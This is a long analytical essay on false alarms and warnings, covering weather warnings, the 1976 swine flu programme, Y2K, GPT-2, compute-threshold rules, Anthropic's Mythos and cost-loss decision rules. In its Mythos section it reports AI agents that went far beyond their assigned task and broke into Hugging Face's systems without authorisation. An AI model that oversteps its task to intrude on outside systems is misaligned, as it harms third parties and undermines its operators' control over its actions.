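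None of the three studies could assign false alarms to people at random. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, point out that where people live affects how many false alarms they hear and much else, such as their income and the risks they are used to. Suppose tornadoes in one area are unusually hard to see on radar. Forecasters there might issue more false alarms and give less notice of real tornadoes, so the area would have a high false alarm ratio and a high death toll even if nobody had stopped responding to warnings. Simmons and Sutter tried to allow for such differences, but a statistical model can only allow for differences that someone has measured.

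It is also unclear how a county's false-alarm ratio could affect people who don't know it. A family may hesitate because the last three sirens were false alarms, without calculating a percentage. Or the ratio may reflect something else about the county. Trainor and colleagues acknowledge that part of the causal explanation is still missing.

False alarms, then, plausibly cause some deaths. But the surveys don't support the idea that everyone stops responding, as the villagers do in the fable. Nautilus reports that in Lim and colleagues' surveys, people in areas with many false alarms still sought shelter at some of the highest rates.

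### Evacuations and close calls

Trainor and colleagues list several studies that found no significant effect of false alarms on later decisions to leave home, including Dow and Cutter's 1998 study of repeated hurricane evacuation orders. A larger effect might have been expected for hurricanes, because evacuating is far more disruptive than spending a few minutes in the basement.

Many people ignore evacuation orders for reasons other than false alarms. LeClerc reports that 40% of Gulf Coast residents disobeyed mandatory orders before Hurricane Ike in 2008, despite a warning of "certain death". *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (PR Newswire, 2015) reports that residents explain such decisions by citing travel costs, dangerous roads and looters. Observers can therefore easily blame an earlier false alarm for a poor response that had other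 causes.

People may also forgive a hurricane warning when the storm turns away, because they can see that the hurricane was real. In a 2007 paper, Barnes and colleagues argued for placing warnings on a continuum rather than sorting them into right and wrong, which leaves room for close calls such as a tornado that just misses the warned area.

Many people already make this kind of distinction. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, ranging from a storm spotter's honest mistake to a lie. About 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes. The official false alarm ratio counts near hits and blunders the same way. The study found no reliable link between how people defined a false alarm and whether they protected themselves, although it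 would make sense for people to resent only the blunders.

People can also react to the same false alarm in opposite ways. In January 2018, a state agency mistakenly told everyone in Hawaii that a ballistic missile was on its way, and took 38 minutes to send a correction. In a later survey, one person said he could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be more willing to take precautions next time.

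### False alarms in the laboratory

In experiments, researchers can decide who gets the false alarms, so they don't have to compare different places. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had 354 students play the role of a company that salts roads. Salting cost $1,000 a day, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000. Salting was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was above 20%, so even good advice produced many false alarms.

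Students followed the advice less often and earned less when 68% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64% were, PR Newswire reports. But reducing false alarms slightly below the usual level made no significant difference. Telling students the probability of a freeze did more to get them to follow the advice and improve their decisions.

Hembach-Stunden and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 2,000 people in Britain. Each person played a game of ten seasons, starting every season with 500 points. An extreme season would wipe out these points unless the player had bought protection. Players saw a forecast of the chance of an extreme season, plus a warning if that chance was 60% or more, and then stated the most they would pay for protection. For nine seasons, one group got accurate forecasts, another got forecasts that often exaggerated the danger, and a third got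 forecasts that often understated it. In the tenth season everyone got an accurate forecast, so the groups differed only in their earlier experience.

| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Share of warnings that were false | Average offer after a warning in season ten | Average offer without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | About 25% | 330 points | 170 points |
| Prone to false alarms | About 58% | 305 points | 170 points |
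| Prone to missed alarms | About 81% | 349 points | 202 points |

The false alarms lowered the average offer after a warning by only 25 points. By my calculation from the design's probabilities, a player who knew how the forecasts worked and multiplied the chance of a loss by its size would have offered about 145 points less than with accurate forecasts. The players had only nine seasons to learn how the forecasts worked, but they discounted the warnings much less than the record justified.

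More surprisingly, the group with missed alarms offered the most for protection, even though it got few warnings and most of them were false. These players had repeatedly seen disasters arrive without warning, and they seem to have concluded that the forecasts understated the danger. A forecaster who withholds warnings to protect her credibility can therefore lose it by missing disasters. Trainor and colleagues describe a survey by Ripberger and colleagues that similarly linked both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the Weather Service.

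False alarms had a small but lasting effect. Those in the first three seasons reduced offers in the tenth about as much as recent ones did. The stated probability mattered more than either kind of error, and even players who had experienced false alarms offered more when the forecast gave a higher chance of an extreme season. However, the players had only a few pounds at stake and did not have to leave home.

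### What carries over to technology

These experiments and surveys all deal with physical hazards, so applying them to technology forecasts is partly guesswork. The cry-wolf effect occurs only when people find out that an alarm was false. Breznitz's subjects learned this when the shock was cancelled, and the British players learned it at the end of each season. Nobody can learn before 2036 whether Evan Hubinger's warning of extinction within ten years was a false alarm.

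Technology warnings have no agreed all-clear, so people decide for themselves when one has failed. Some remember false alarms that may never have been raised, as did those who questioned Grace about an earlier GPT model. Tornado warnings have the opposite problem. Nobody announces the false alarms, and most people think there are few. If people's impressions of false alarms match the facts as poorly in technology as they do in weather, a warner's reputation may depend more on what people say about her record than on the record.

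A weather service also has one name and one record, whereas people tend to treat everyone who warns about technology as a single speaker. American emergency alerts to mobile phones are a closer comparison. In the system's first ten years, agencies following their own standards sent more than 84,000 of them. Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings, told Nautilus that agencies don't think broadly enough about how their messages affect other places. Someone tired of alerts about missing people can switch off alerts and then miss one about a tornado. Similarly, a careful AI researcher can lose her audience because of a careless one, and her own restraint does little to prevent it.

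Suspicion of motives probably makes this worse. The Weather Service has nothing to sell, yet a few of Trainor and colleagues' respondents still described false alarms as lies. A company that warns about its own product starts with less trust, so the fairly reassuring results on weather warnings may be too optimistic a guide to how people will respond to warnings about AI.

Households can also respond to a tornado warning with little effort, by taking shelter for a few minutes, whereas responding to warnings about technology mostly requires governments and companies to do expensive work for years. A survey of whether households take shelter is therefore poor evidence of how a legislature will behave. Officials might go on preparing after the public has lost interest, or drop the subject while the public is still worried.

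In at least one case, a false alarm about a technology did not stop people from responding to a later warning. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, which discusses a book by Allan Mazur, describes the reception of *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 attack on pesticides. Her readers remembered a recent false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries, but they also remembered the true alarm about thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, and they took up her warning. It is impossible to know whether they would have responded more strongly without the cranberry scare.

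Jones may be right that people trust AI companies less after years of dramatic claims, but that doesn't mean they have stopped responding. Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew a huge audience, and politicians called for hearings. This response shows that people were still paying attention, whether or not they believed him.

### How to warn people again

The best-supported advice is to state a probability, which improved the students' decisions in LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment. The experiment with British players couldn't test whether this helps, because all of them saw probabilities, but they kept responding to the numbers even after many false alarms. Stating a probability also reminds listeners that a warning can be sound even if nothing happens. Mackie compares this to fire insurance, which isn't a waste just because the house doesn't burn down. The benefit may be smaller for technology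 forecasts, because the students' probabilities were based on historical weather data, while a probability of AI catastrophe is mostly personal judgement and may be missing from headlines.

People who issue warnings should also explain their false alarms. Mackie says that people who understand why an alarm was false usually respond just as well to the next one. This claim comes from a briefing note rather than a trial, so it deserves less confidence than the advice about probabilities, but explaining takes little effort. A technology forecaster should say whether the danger was never there, is taking longer than expected or was averted because somebody acted, and how likely they now think it is.

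Giving credit for near misses has the weakest support. It fits the way many people already think about false alarms, but the surveys don't show that it changes what they do. Mackie also uses "near miss" for an event that nobody warned of and that could have done harm but didn't. This differs from Barnes and colleagues' close call, so a forecaster should say which she means and, in advance, what would count. If she predicts that an AI system will shut down a power grid, she could specify that a break-in to the grid's controls would be a close call but a break-in to the company's email would not. If she decides this only after the deadline, she can call almost anything a near miss, and her listeners will have good reason to trust her less.

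## What became of warnings that were called false alarms

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, there may never have been any danger, people may have acted in time to prevent it, or the danger may have been real but further off than predicted. These cases are easy to confuse, since nothing happens in any of them. Some people also go on calling a warning a false alarm after events have confirmed it.

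### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), is the one systematic review of warnings called false alarms. The agency's first volume, in 2001, covered only warnings that people wrongly ignored. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for examples and found 88, mostly in the work of a few writers who think that governments overreact to risks.

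Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a genuine false alarm, or "regulatory false positive", only if it passed two tests. A regulator must have acted on the suspected risk, for instance with a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Later evidence must also have given scientists at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity didn't pose that risk. They looked for this evidence first in reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then in national reviews, then in journals. If experts disagreed, Hansen and Tickner usually ruled that the case was not a false positive.

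Counting the entries in their list of cases gives these totals.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

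The other three false positives were the American swine flu programme of 1976, a maize disease that did much less damage in 1971 than officials expected, and official reluctance to allow food irradiation. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false positives is misplaced.

The count of four false alarms depends heavily on how their rules define one. Four is 5% of the list, but the share could rise to 41% if all 32 undecided risks turned out to be harmless. Adding the 11 alarms on which no regulator acted would take it to 53%. Counting all of these as false alarms is too generous to the critics, because some of the risks may well be real.

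Responding to an earlier publication of the same review, Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that its criteria could classify even a non-existent risk as "real". For example, the reviewers counted the lack of a known safe exposure level as evidence that a risk was real, and they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify the cases somewhat differently, but are confident that genuine false positives would still be few.

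The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, complains on the Cambridge Network site that under these rules an alarm can't count as false unless a government has acted on it. The complaint is fair, because a false alarm can do damage without any regulation. Fewer British parents had their children vaccinated after the MMR scare. But the group wrongly says that the review left the question of the MMR vaccine open. Hansen and Tickner report that large studies found no link with autism, and they exclude the case because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine.

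The review could also call a risk real when the original warning was inaccurate. Some critics had claimed that acid rain was little or no threat to American forests. A federal research programme found in 1996 that most forests showed no known damage, but that certain sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir, did. The review therefore called the risk real, although a warning that forests were dying across the country would have been badly wrong.

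Hansen and Tickner's 5% is also not a base rate for false alarms, because they started from cases that critics had already called false alarms and counted only those where the government had acted and scientific evidence had cleared the suspected hazard. The Weather Service, by contrast, counts every warning, and about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false. The review does show that most of the risks listed by the people most eager to find regulatory false alarms were real or unresolved.

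### The pandemic of 1976

Early in 1976, a new influenza virus infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one soldier died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people, and nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. Some of the other reasons for alarm were weaker, such as a theory that major epidemics came every eleven years, which was based on three epidemics, in 1946, 1957 and 1968.

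Officials had to decide quickly because manufacturers, who grew influenza vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, had just finished the next season's supply. If they slaughtered their roosters, as they normally did then, they couldn't start again for several months. In March, the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, proposed making enough vaccine for everyone in the country, arguing in a memo that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Ford agreed, and Congress provided the money.

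The programme immunised more than 40 million people in ten weeks, and the pandemic never came. Meanwhile, doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, among vaccinated people. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December.

By then the CDC had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* gives the excess in 1976 as about ten cases per million vaccinations, or 400 to 450 cases in all. It also reports that 3 to 10% of people with the syndrome die and a fifth still can't walk after six months. At those rates, the vaccine would have killed between 12 and 45 people and left 80 to 90 unable to walk after six months.

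According to Hansen and Tickner, the federal government spent over $100 million on the programme, and state and local agencies spent another $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and settling them probably cost about as much as the federal programme. By comparison, the 1968 pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion.

Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, defend the decision and argue that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. David Sencer ran the CDC in 1976 and lost his job over the affair, so he isn't a neutral judge. But Hansen and Tickner, who class the case as a false positive, also say the decision wasn't obviously wrong, even in hindsight.

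The better criticism is of the decision to vaccinate people without waiting for a clearer sign of a pandemic. A member of the CDC's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until then. Production had to start right away because of the roosters, but clinics might have delayed the injections, which were what hurt people. The usual answer is that influenza spreads faster than clinics can vaccinate. In 1957 they had given only about a quarter of the doses before the massive outbreaks began. This argument is serious, but the committee never properly discussed it. Evidence for waiting also accumulated over the following months. When British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four developed minor symptoms and the other two had none. The researchers concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely.

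Officials reconsidered the programme more than once but continued it. Sencer and Millar think its status as a presidential initiative made it harder to change or stop. The warning was reasonable, and much of the harm came from a plan with no good point at which to pause.

Other wrong warnings did much less harm. American regulators required a warning label on saccharin from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism probably didn't apply to people. Shoppers could still buy saccharin, and Hansen and Tickner suggest that the scare encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners.

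### The millennium bug

Older computer systems often stored the year as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Experts feared that power stations would shut down, airlines would stop flying and benefit payments would be late. John Koskinen, who led the American government's preparations, estimated that the world spent $200 billion, half of it in the United States, according to Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999). Other estimates ranged from $300 to $500 billion, according to Slate.

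On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and television commentators soon decided the public had been duped. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, defended the spending on preparations as necessary. It listed hundreds of faults, including late Medicare payments, double billing by credit card companies and trouble with a spy satellite system, but organisations fixed most of them quickly.

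These faults show that the bug was real, but they are a poor guide to what would have happened without the repairs, because organisations had generally repaired their most important systems first. Several American utility companies told the Senate that their work had prevented widespread failures. They had an interest in saying this because they had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the work, but they had also seen the faults in their own systems.

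At least one prominent part of the warning was wrong. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2 to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery, to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 found a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Much of the public fear had been about machinery, so this alone would have justified a calmer tone by December 1999.

Sceptics point to countries that spent far less and had no more trouble. The Senate committee called the lack of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising". It suggested that American analysts had known little about other countries' dependence on computers and had underestimated how much repair work those countries did in the last two months of 1999. Late starters could copy methods that early starters had worked out, and many temporarily set their clocks back. Some may also have kept quiet about faults. Thirty-two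 countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported faults in many of them.

Slate replies to the sceptics that the United States had larger and more complex systems, and that Britain, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands spent about as much per person. The first point is reasonable, but the second doesn't answer the sceptics' argument, which is about the countries that spent little. Answering it properly would require comparing similar systems, some repaired and some not, and nobody seems to have collected those figures.

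No one looked very hard for waste in Y2K spending. In January 2000, a House of Representatives subcommittee concluded that the federal government's share, more than $8 billion, had been well spent. According to Computerworld's *Congress* (2000), the subcommittee hadn't checked this and relied on the fact that companies had spent heavily too. But companies can overreact to the same warnings as governments. Leon Kappelman, a professor of information systems who had worked on the preparations, told Slate that 80 to 90% of the money was well spent, which would mean Americans wasted $10 to $20 billion.

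The best reading of Y2K is that programmers averted a great deal of expensive disruption, but the fear of failing machinery was mostly wrong. Nobody knows how much of the $100 billion went on preventing real disruption and how much on unfounded fears. Someone who says "it didn't happen because we fixed it" should be able to point to the faults that people found and fixed, as many organisations could after Y2K.

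### GPT-2 and the script that followed

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly fluent paragraphs, but released only a small version. In the investment newsletter *The Company Who Cried Wolf*, Ormond (2026) treats this as the start of a "familiar script" in which an AI company declares its model too dangerous to release and enjoys the publicity. He points out that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, led research at OpenAI at the time.

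OpenAI's actual claim was modest. The company worried that people would use the full model to impersonate others online or to mass-produce misleading news stories, spam and abuse. It described holding the model back as an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Over the following months it released progressively larger versions while it studied the risk. It published the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

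The GPT-2 warning was about everyday misuse, so it was not a failed prediction of catastrophe. Its main drawback was that outside researchers waited nine months for the full model. The delay does not seem to have averted the misuse, since no great wave of fake news from GPT-2 followed once anybody could download it. The warning is better described as premature, because the model wrote too poorly to be of much use to a propagandist. The fraud and deepfakes that Philip Ball lists among AI's present harms come from its more capable successors.

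The GPT-2 case is therefore fair evidence that OpenAI misjudged how soon such misuse would matter, but not that it wrongly predicted the end of the world.

### A rule is not a prediction

Critics also accuse AI safety advocates of raising false alarms when they propose rules for models that later prove harmless. Many of these proposals use a compute threshold, so the rules apply to any model trained with more than a certain number of calculations. In 2023, The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, proposed strict duties for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have had to accept outside audits, tighten their security, and promise to stop developing, or even withdraw, any model they couldn't show to be "absolutely trustworthy".

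The lower limit was already out of date, because Meta had released a model above it, Llama 2, that summer for anyone to download. No catastrophe followed. The European Union's AI Act later set the threshold for its most demanding rules at 10²⁵, a hundred times the lower limit.

But The Future Society hadn't said that a model above 10²³ would cause a disaster. A city that inspects every building over six storeys isn't predicting that they will all burn down, and a year without fires doesn't show that the inspections were a mistake. People make the same error about the 2023 open letter that asked companies to pause the training of their largest models for six months. They cite it as a failed prophecy, but it gave no date for a catastrophe.

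The distinction can also be too convenient for the advocates. Every proposal implies that the danger is likely enough to justify the burden it imposes, so a heavier burden implies a higher probability. An advocate who asks for an audit may think that the chance of serious harm is one in a thousand. One who wants developers to withdraw any model that isn't "absolutely trustworthy" must think that the chance is much higher, or that the model is worth very little. Critics can fairly ask for that number or argue that the threshold was set too low, as The Future Society's probably was, but they can't score a proposed rule as a prediction with a probability of 100%.

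Low thresholds can still damage an advocate's reputation. A company that had to fill in forms for a dozen harmless models will take the next proposal less seriously, whatever its authors said about probabilities.

### Novices in the laboratory

AI companies and their critics have both warned that chatbots could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Most evidence came from written tests of the models, which don't measure whether a beginner could use their answers in a laboratory. A randomised trial published in 2026 tested this by giving 153 novices a series of basic laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

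A sceptic can fairly say that mid-2025 models made no visible difference to whether a beginner succeeded. That is evidence against the more dramatic warnings about those models, and it is better evidence than test scores.

The result doesn't settle the matter, because the percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other. With numbers that small, a rough calculation can't rule out that AI help nearly tripled the chance of success or cut it by three-quarters. The result also can't be applied to the models of late 2026, which are considerably more capable, or to people who already have laboratory training and need help with only one difficult step.

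It is too early to call these warnings wrong or premature. Anyone who said in 2025 that chatbots already let any amateur make a weapon was probably wrong, but the lack of such a weapon so far barely counts against a forecast that gave it a small chance within a few years. The trial is most useful as a baseline, because repeating it with newer models would show whether the danger is growing.

### Mythos

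In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities for general release. The company instead gave access to a short list of partners under an initiative called Project Glasswing.

Ormond called this "clever theatre". He makes the familiar charge of criti-hype, and also argues that the warning hid a shortage of computing power. Anthropic couldn't serve the customers it already had, so he thinks limiting access was probably also a business decision. That could well be true, but the model could still be dangerous.

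Ormond also quotes David Kennedy, a former hacker for the National Security Agency who now runs a security company. Kennedy thought Mythos "very, very overhyped" because he believed Anthropic had exaggerated the difference between its model and everyone else's. But in the same interview he said that AI models already on public sale could make a cybercriminal enormously more effective, even one who doesn't understand hacking.

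By then, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had published an independent assessment. In one test, Mythos completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack in three of ten attempts. If every step were equally hard and a single failure ended the attack, that would mean a success rate of about 96% per step. The institute described the model as a step up from earlier ones, a description Ormond contrasts with the "dire hype".

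An attacker who can easily try again doesn't need a high success rate. Three successes in ten attempts is a rate of 30%. At that rate, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success, and ten have a 97% chance. These figures are uncertain because the 30% rate comes from only ten attempts, and the true rate could be anywhere from below 10% to above 60%. Real networks may also have staff who notice the first attempt and block the second.

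Gary Marcus responded to the alarm about Mythos by saying that the model was close to the existing trend. That is a good answer to the claim that the model was a sudden leap, but a weak answer to the claim that it was dangerous, because a steady trend can cross a dangerous level without speeding up. Scott Alexander gives the example of a patient who doubled his dose once without harm and was killed when he doubled it again.

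In July 2026, AI companies began to disclose that their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems without authorisation. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents went far beyond their assigned task and broke into Hugging Face. These events confirm the general warning that AI systems could carry out real attacks that nobody had asked for.

They don't confirm everything Anthropic said in April. The agents at Hugging Face belonged to a different company, and Melanie Mitchell blames that company's poor security. Anthropic claimed that a general release of Mythos Preview would be irresponsible. It didn't release the model generally, so nobody can observe what would have happened. Its caution may have averted serious attacks or merely inconvenienced customers, including defenders outside the partner list who could have used the model to find weaknesses in their own systems.

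The intrusions did not persuade everyone. In September 2026, after Amodei had called for slower development, a VICE writer still qualified an account of the Hugging Face attack with "if any of the facts of the story were true". The article mentions the investor Michael Burry, who argues that a slowdown would suit the biggest AI companies, but his argument has no bearing on whether the agents broke in.

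### What disbelief cost

Sceptics dismissed Anthropic's April 2026 warning before the intrusions that July, but no published account of the intrusions seems to show that their disbelief did any harm. To show that, an account would have to identify a government or company that heard the warning, could have acted on it, didn't because it disbelieved it, and suffered damage that earlier action would have prevented.

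The available evidence points mostly to causes other than scepticism about AI. OpenAI can hardly have thought its agents were incapable of hacking, since it was testing how well they could do it. Its staff may have underestimated what the agents would do with a route to the internet, but that is a narrower mistake than dismissing AI as hype. The British government didn't ignore Mythos, since its own institute tested the model within days. The partners in Project Glasswing got early access so they could repair their software.

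Governments have been slow to strengthen other defences, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to the legislation and money required. Hansen and Tickner add that regulators hesitate because an agency that admits to a danger must then act on it, and the affected industry may accuse it of spreading hysteria. Officials can fully believe a warning and still delay for any of these reasons.

There was also very little time to prepare. The American government began work on the millennium bug in 1995, almost five years before the deadline. The July intrusions came only about three months after the Mythos announcement, and a large organisation that believed the announcement in April might still not have finished its repairs by then. Disbelief during those months probably had less effect than disbelief over the previous several years, when forecasters were underestimating how quickly AI would improve.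 But a low forecast does harm only if someone relies on it, and nobody has traced a neglected defence to such a forecast.

Ormond cites a case in which someone used AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies and take a huge number of citizens' records, and a report by the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% in 2025. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and attackers who used AI might have succeeded without it. Even taken at face value, these examples show harm from AI-assisted crime. Disbelief contributed to that harm only if the victims put off a defence because they thought the threat was exaggerated.

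Other fields have much better evidence that ignoring a warning can kill people. The European Environment Agency's first volume described early warnings about asbestos and BSE, the cattle disease that spread to people, and in both cases some of the deaths were avoidable. Historians could reconstruct who knew what because the harm unfolded over years and produced many official documents. The equivalent for AI would be something like the minutes of a hospital board that postponed a security upgrade in May 2026 because its members thought the warnings were marketing. Such minutes may exist, but few organisations would publish them voluntarily, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that disbelief did no harm.

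## When a doubtful forecast justifies preparation

A hospital board that doubted the warnings about Mythos in May 2026 might still have had good reason to pay for a security upgrade. Whether it did depended on how likely an attack was, how much the upgrade cost and how much damage it would prevent. Meteorologists have a simple rule for weighing these factors.

### The break-even probability

Suppose that an event with probability p would cause a loss of L, and that preparation costing C would prevent the whole loss. Preparing costs C whether or not the event happens, while not preparing has an expected cost of pL. Preparing is therefore cheaper on average if p is greater than C/L. If an upgrade costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of damage from an attack, the break-even probability is 5%. A board that puts the chance of an attack at 10% should pay for the upgrade, even though it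 thinks the attack probably won't happen.

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) calculate when the boy in Aesop's fable should raise the alarm. Six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they respond, so the cost C is $60. A wolf takes three sheep worth $200 each, so the loss L is $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above C/L, or 10%. Even if his estimates are perfectly reliable, up to 90% of his shouts could be false alarms, but the villagers in the fable stop responding after two or three.

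In Katja Grace's version, a wolf attack is a hundred times as bad as an alarm, so raising the alarm breaks even when the probability of an attack is 1%. That is why she accepts ninety-nine false alarms for each real attack.

Her calculation treats the village as a single person, but the people who respond to a warning often stand to lose more or less than the person who gives it. Suppose an attack would be a hundred times as bad as an alarm for the shepherd, but only ten times as bad for his neighbours, who own few of the sheep. At a 5% chance of a wolf, he wants them to come, but they would do better to stay at home. If he calls them anyway, they may learn to ignore him even when the chance is 20% and coming would be worthwhile for them.

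Many people who warn about technology call for precautions that would mostly burden others, as when a researcher calls for a pause in AI development. People can also be too careless when others bear the consequences. A company that releases a risky product keeps the profit, while strangers may suffer most of the damage.

### When false alarms reduce compliance

Roulston and Smith then consider what happens if some people ignore warnings. If a share q of people comply, the expected cost after a warning is qC + (1 − q)pL. If q doesn't depend on how often the forecaster warns, the best threshold for warning is still C/L. But if false alarms make people less likely to comply, the forecaster has to choose between warning of more events and having more people comply.

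In the simplest example, the forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and she warns only when the probability is above a threshold, t. The share of people who comply equals t, so if the threshold is 30%, 30% of people comply. Her warnings cover a share 1 − t² of the events. If precautions cost almost nothing, she prevents t(1 − t²) of the total loss, a share that is highest when t is 1/√3, or about 58%.

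At that threshold she prevents about 38% of the loss. If she followed the usual rule and warned at 1%, hardly anyone would listen and she would prevent only about 1% of the loss. Roulston and Smith note that the UK Met Office used a threshold of 60% for early warnings of severe weather. Imperfect compliance might justify that threshold, which would look far too high if everyone complied.

The example assumes a very strong cry-wolf effect, whereas false alarms in the British experiment only slightly reduced what players would pay for protection. Roulston and Smith also try a milder version, in which about 40% of people comply with a forecaster who warns when the probability reaches 1%, and 79% comply with one who waits until it reaches 30%. If the break-even probability is 1%, the best warning threshold is then about 30%, and using it can cut the expected cost by more than half.

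Raising the threshold helps much less when the danger is rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. They respond only to nearly certain forecasts, which the forecaster can hardly ever give. In this case, Roulston and Smith find that the best threshold reduces the expected cost by less than 5%. Warnings of AI catastrophe probably resemble this case most closely, so someone who keeps quiet about a small risk to protect her credibility may gain very little.

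Forecasters can avoid choosing a threshold by publishing the probability instead. The shepherd can then act at 1% and his neighbours at 10%. Probabilities helped the students in the road-salting experiment, but *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) cites earlier research in which people given probabilities still fell short of the best possible decisions.

### Acting now or waiting

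The basic rule covers only two choices, to prepare or not. A sceptic usually proposes a third, which is to wait until the evidence is clearer. Whether waiting is sensible depends on how much protection people can still get by then.

Suppose preparation costs 10 and the loss is 200 if the danger is real. Preparing now halves that loss to 100. Waiting for confirmation saves the 10 if the danger is not real. But if it is real, so little time is left that the same preparation cuts the loss by only a fifth, to 160.

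| | Cost if the event happens | Cost if it doesn't | Expected cost at 5% | Expected cost at 24% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 110 | 10 | 15 | 34 |
| Wait for confirmation | 170 | 0 | 8.5 | 40.8 |
| Never act | 200 | 0 | 10 | 48 |

A warning from the skilled forecaster described earlier raises the probability of the event from 5% to 24%. At 5% it is best to wait, but at 24% it is best to act now, so her warning should change the decision even though it is probably a false alarm.

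The expected cost is 10 + 100p for acting now and 170p for waiting, so acting now is better if p is above one in seven, or about 14%. This threshold is higher than the 5% you get by dividing 10 by 200, because acting now prevents only half the loss and waiting still prevents some of it.

A sceptic who puts the probability at 20% and a believer who puts it at 90% should both act now, so they don't need to settle their argument first. If the sceptic says 5% and the believer says 24%, they should do different things, and each choice is reasonable given their estimate.

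Two people can also agree on the probability and disagree about waiting. If confirmation would come early enough to cut the loss by 45%, the break-even probability for acting now rises from 14% to 50%. If confirmation would come too late to help, the break-even probability falls to 10%. If both people put the probability at 24%, the one who expects early confirmation should wait and the one who expects late confirmation should act. They would do better to discuss when confirmation would come than to argue about the probability.

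Sometimes people can start the slow part of the preparation and postpone the rest. In 1976, American officials could have made the swine flu vaccine immediately and postponed the injections.

### How long a secret has to last

Lead time matters especially for encryption, because an attacker can copy a message years before he can read it. Most online security relies on two methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which use calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two huge primes in an instant, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a powerful enough quantum computer could recover them quickly (Gongora, *Digital security*). Nobody has built one yet. Post-quantum cryptography uses problems that should be hard even for quantum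 computers.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. A hospital that waits to upgrade its encryption until somebody builds a quantum computer that can break it could protect its new messages, but not the ones attackers had already copied.

The mathematician Michele Mosca devised an inequality for deciding when to start switching to new encryption. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the switch will take, and z the number of years until somebody can break the old encryption. If x + y is greater than z, some of the data will be exposed while it still needs to be secret.

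Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 20 years and needs four years to switch to new encryption. The last records it sends with the old encryption must stay secret until year 24. If somebody can break that encryption in year 10, those records will be exposed for 14 years. A sceptic who expects the break in year 20 should still tell the hospital to start now, because the last records would be exposed for four years. Payment details that must stay secret for only three years would need protection until year seven, so neither the sceptic nor someone who expects the break in year 10 would consider the switch urgent. They would disagree about data that must stay secret for ten years, because the last of it would need protection until year 14.

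Digital signatures, which prove that a message or software update is genuine, usually have an x (the time the protection must last) close to zero, because an attacker has to forge them while people still accept them. But y, the time needed to replace them, can be very long. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the NSA's warning that the method for checking signatures may be hard to update once it is built into a device. If buyers choose the wrong equipment today, it could be very expensive to replace later.

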